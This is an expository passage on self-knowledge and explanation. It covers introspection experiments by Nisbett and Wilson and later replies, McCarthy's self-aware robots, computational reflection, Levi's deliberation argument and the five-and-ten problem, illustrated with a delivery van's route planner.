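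In another experiment, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to judge a job applicant from a long file. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants then reported how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Outside observers, who never saw the file, predicted the same influences from one-line descriptions. The table shows how well the participants' reports correlated with the facts' real effects and with the observers' predictions.

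| Judgement | Reports and real effects | Reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what should matter. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Each correlation is based on averages for only five facts, so the three low ones in the middle column are imprecise, but participants agreed closely with observers in every row.

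Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report of their reasons shows awareness of those reasons only if it is more accurate than the predictions of observers who have just a general description of the situation. This resembles the standard of privileged access that Aoki and colleagues, among others, apply to language models.

A customer can accept an explanation from an agent with less access to itself. The reports about intelligence were correct, and someone who wanted the reasons would hardly care that an observer could have supplied them. But people gave the inaccurate reports in the same way, so a listener who had only the reports could not have told which to believe.

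### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Several critics argued that these experiments asked people for information they could never have had. Ericsson and Simon, who studied thinking aloud, held that people can report what they paid attention to if they are asked soon enough and asked for the memory itself. A student who had read only one version of the drowning scene had no memory of comparing it with another, so to answer correctly, the student would have had to read the scene afresh without the crib passage. In terms of the ladder, the student remembered some of the state but had no copy to run.

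Ericsson and Simon also objected to the wording of some of the researchers' questions. In one study, an interviewer told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had, a question that prompts people to theorize more than to remember.

Ericsson and Simon drew a different lesson from a 1931 experiment by Maier that Nisbett and Wilson had cited. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and Maier gave a hint by casually setting one of them swinging. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had found the solution. But Ericsson and Simon noted that everyone who described more than one step did mention it. Those who left it out described the solution as arriving all at once, and may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

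Smith and Miller (1978) replied that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim so that no evidence could refute it. They also criticised the statistics in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their reasons. They recommended asking under what conditions people have access, instead of whether they ever do. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to treating agreement with observers as evidence that people lack access. The objection has some force, because a participant who remembers the real reason and an observer who guesses it will also agree.

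In their best-known example, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that this tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can introspect on the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report having compared the weave of each pair without knowing that position had made the difference. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help someone who asks "why?", because that person wants to know the cause.

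The strongest evidence against Nisbett and Wilson is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

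Morris and colleagues then made the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. Those people evidently had information that their choices didn't reveal.

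Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature and only had to name it. Excluding such participants, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features, such as whether they had considered only the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

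A difference in what participants paid attention to can reconcile the two sets of results. In the studies of homes and films, the features were the obvious things to consider, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers had no reason to think about the position of the stockings. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) suggests that people miss many of their mental processes only because their attention is elsewhere, just as viewers busy with another task can miss a gorilla walking through a scene. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's claim would hold for many processes that people don't attend to, but people could learn to observe some of them.

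Morris calls the existing evidence for this idea suggestive at best and proposes a test. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but deny that familiarity has influenced them. Researchers could train people to notice the feeling of familiarity and then check whether they report its influence more accurately. Even if the training works, Morris expects the lowest-level processes, such as the computations behind depth perception, to remain inaccessible to introspection.

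### What McCarthy wanted robots to observe

A robot's designer can choose which of its mental processes are open to inspection, a choice people don't have about their own minds. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), the computer scientist John McCarthy concluded that a robot would need quite a lot of facts about its own mind to do the tasks people give it. He distinguished information that a program can observe from information that merely affects what it does. When a program observes information, it gains new facts about itself that it can reason with.

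A robot of this kind would be able to do the following:

- keep a journal of physical events and of its own reasoning, so that it can refer to what it used to believe
- observe its goals and intentions, and form sentences about them
- observe how it arrived at its beliefs
- answer questions about what it doesn't believe, and why
- know which goals it can currently achieve and what choices it has

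A program can store information, such as its goals, without having access to it. The van's program might keep a list of subgoals, such as reaching the bridge, crossing it and handing over the parcel, and always work on the one at the top. It can't tell anyone what it is trying to do unless it can read the list as well as follow it.

A robot also has to recognise when its memory doesn't settle a question, so that it can look for the answer elsewhere. If the van has no report about a slip road, it has to work out that it doesn't know whether the road is open, rather than assume either answer. That is a fact about its memory, not about the road, and it can be a reason for a decision. For example, "I had no current report on Route 520" may be a faithful explanation for taking I-90, but an explainer could not give it from a list of what the van did believe.

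McCarthy's robot would have access to its state and to many of its alternatives and reasons, but it would not need to observe every low-level step. It would have to use this information while acting, which is more than an explanation requires, because a separate module could read the journal later and produce the explanation. McCarthy wrote that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist, and he expected that designers would not want to copy every feature of human consciousness.

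### Programs that inspect themselves

Computer scientists had already built programming languages that give programs access to their own workings, an ability called computational reflection. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), Brian Cantwell Smith presented one called 3-Lisp. An interpreter, the software that runs a program, normally keeps track of the expression it is working on, the current values of the variables and what to do next. A 3-Lisp program can examine or change all three as ordinary data, then continue running.

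In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Pattie Maes applied the idea to languages in which programs consist of objects that send one another messages. Each object can have a "meta-object", which holds information about how the object works and can control what happens when a message arrives. An engineer could give the van's route-finding object a meta-object that logs every incoming message, without rewriting the route-finder.

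Maes required a causal connection between a system and its description of itself. When the system changes, the description changes with it, and editing the description changes how the system behaves. This helps keep explanations faithful, because the description can't go out of date the way a programmer's comments can. However, an explainer only needs to read the description, and one that can also edit it could change the decision it is supposed to explain.

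A program that records every step it takes can never finish recording, because writing each entry is also a step that needs an entry. Smith's design for reflection has a similar regress. The interpreter for 3-Lisp is itself a 3-Lisp program, which needs another interpreter to run it, so the design describes an infinite tower of interpreters. A real computer can still run it because all the interpreters beyond a certain level behave in the standard way, and the computer only has to create the levels that a program inspects or changes.

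A log can avoid the regress even more simply, by covering the planner's steps and leaving out the recorder's. A thousand steps then produce a thousand entries. The recorder can even include its own work if it makes entries rarely enough. For example, suppose it writes one entry for every 1,000 steps, and each entry takes 10 steps to write:

1. A million steps by the planner produce 1,000 entries.
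2. Writing those takes 10,000 steps, which produce 10 more entries.
3. Writing those takes 100 steps, too few for another entry.

The log ends at 1,010 entries. Its omissions rarely matter for an explanation, because the recorder can affect the route only by using up time.

### Predicting a choice before making it

So far, more access has meant better explanations at a higher cost. Some philosophers have argued that one kind of self-knowledge would also interfere with choosing. Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), and later work, held that an agent can't deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time, or, in Levi's phrase, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". One version of the argument goes like this:

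1. An agent that is deliberating has to regard several options as open, meaning that for all it knows it might take any of them.
2. Suppose it is certain that it will choose rationally, and already knows which option is the rational one.
3. Then it is certain that it won't take any of the others.
4. The others are no longer open, so its standards of rationality have nothing left to choose between.

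Levi concluded that a deliberating agent should not even assign probabilities to its own options. One argument for this stronger claim is about betting. If the van's program gave itself a 30% chance of taking I-90, it should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it does. But it could win the bet by taking I-90, so the price it would pay is a poor measure of its uncertainty.

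Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), found such arguments unconvincing. Even if bets are a poor way to measure an agent's beliefs about its own choices, the agent may still have such beliefs. James Joyce, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), defended these beliefs on the grounds that an agent can make them true by deciding. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that agents can and should have probabilities for their own options.

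The replies seem right about ordinary predictions. A van that has taken I-90 on 95 of the last 100 mornings with heavy traffic can predict that it will take it again and still compare the two roads. The prediction does no harm as long as it doesn't replace the comparison. Levi's argument is more persuasive about certainty, and a problem from AI research shows how certainty can lead an agent to choose badly.

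### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, examines agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one example, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". When the search finds a proof, the agent takes the $5 if x is greater than y, and otherwise the $10.

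This can go wrong because, in formal logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. "If this van can fly, it is purple" is therefore true of every van that can't fly. The same rule applies to both parts of the statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that the agent finds a proof of S.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, its program makes it take the $5.
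3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if the agent finds a proof of S, S is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own program.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
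7. So there is a proof of S. If the agent comes across it before it finds a proof that favours the $10, it takes the $5.

Everything the agent proved is true, because its proof led it to take the $5, and taking the $5 made the statement about the $10 true. An agent that knew nothing about its own program could not have carried out step 5. It would have had to work out what each note was worth, and would have taken the $10.

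One remedy is a rule that the agent must immediately take any option it proves it won't take. If its proofs are reliable, it will never find such a proof before it acts, because following the rule would make the proof's conclusion false. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it is never certain what it will do. Some of its random choices will be bad, and an option may turn out differently when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it deliberately.

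The van's planner avoids the problem because it doesn't reason about its own choice. It calculates that Route 520 takes 40 minutes by adding up times on a map, and the sum is the same whether or not the van will go that way. A module that forces the planner to use Route 520 gets its answer the same way.

Levi's argument and the five-and-ten problem both concern an agent that predicts its own choice before making it, so neither is an objection to keeping records that someone reads afterwards. By the time the customer asks about I-90, the van has already chosen, so the log can't change its choice. A designer has to be more careful with an explainer that runs a copy of the planner in advance, for example to prepare an answer before the van sets off. If the result reaches the planner while it is still choosing, the planner will have a prediction of its own choice as an input. The designer can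 prevent this by letting information flow from the planner to the explainer but not back.
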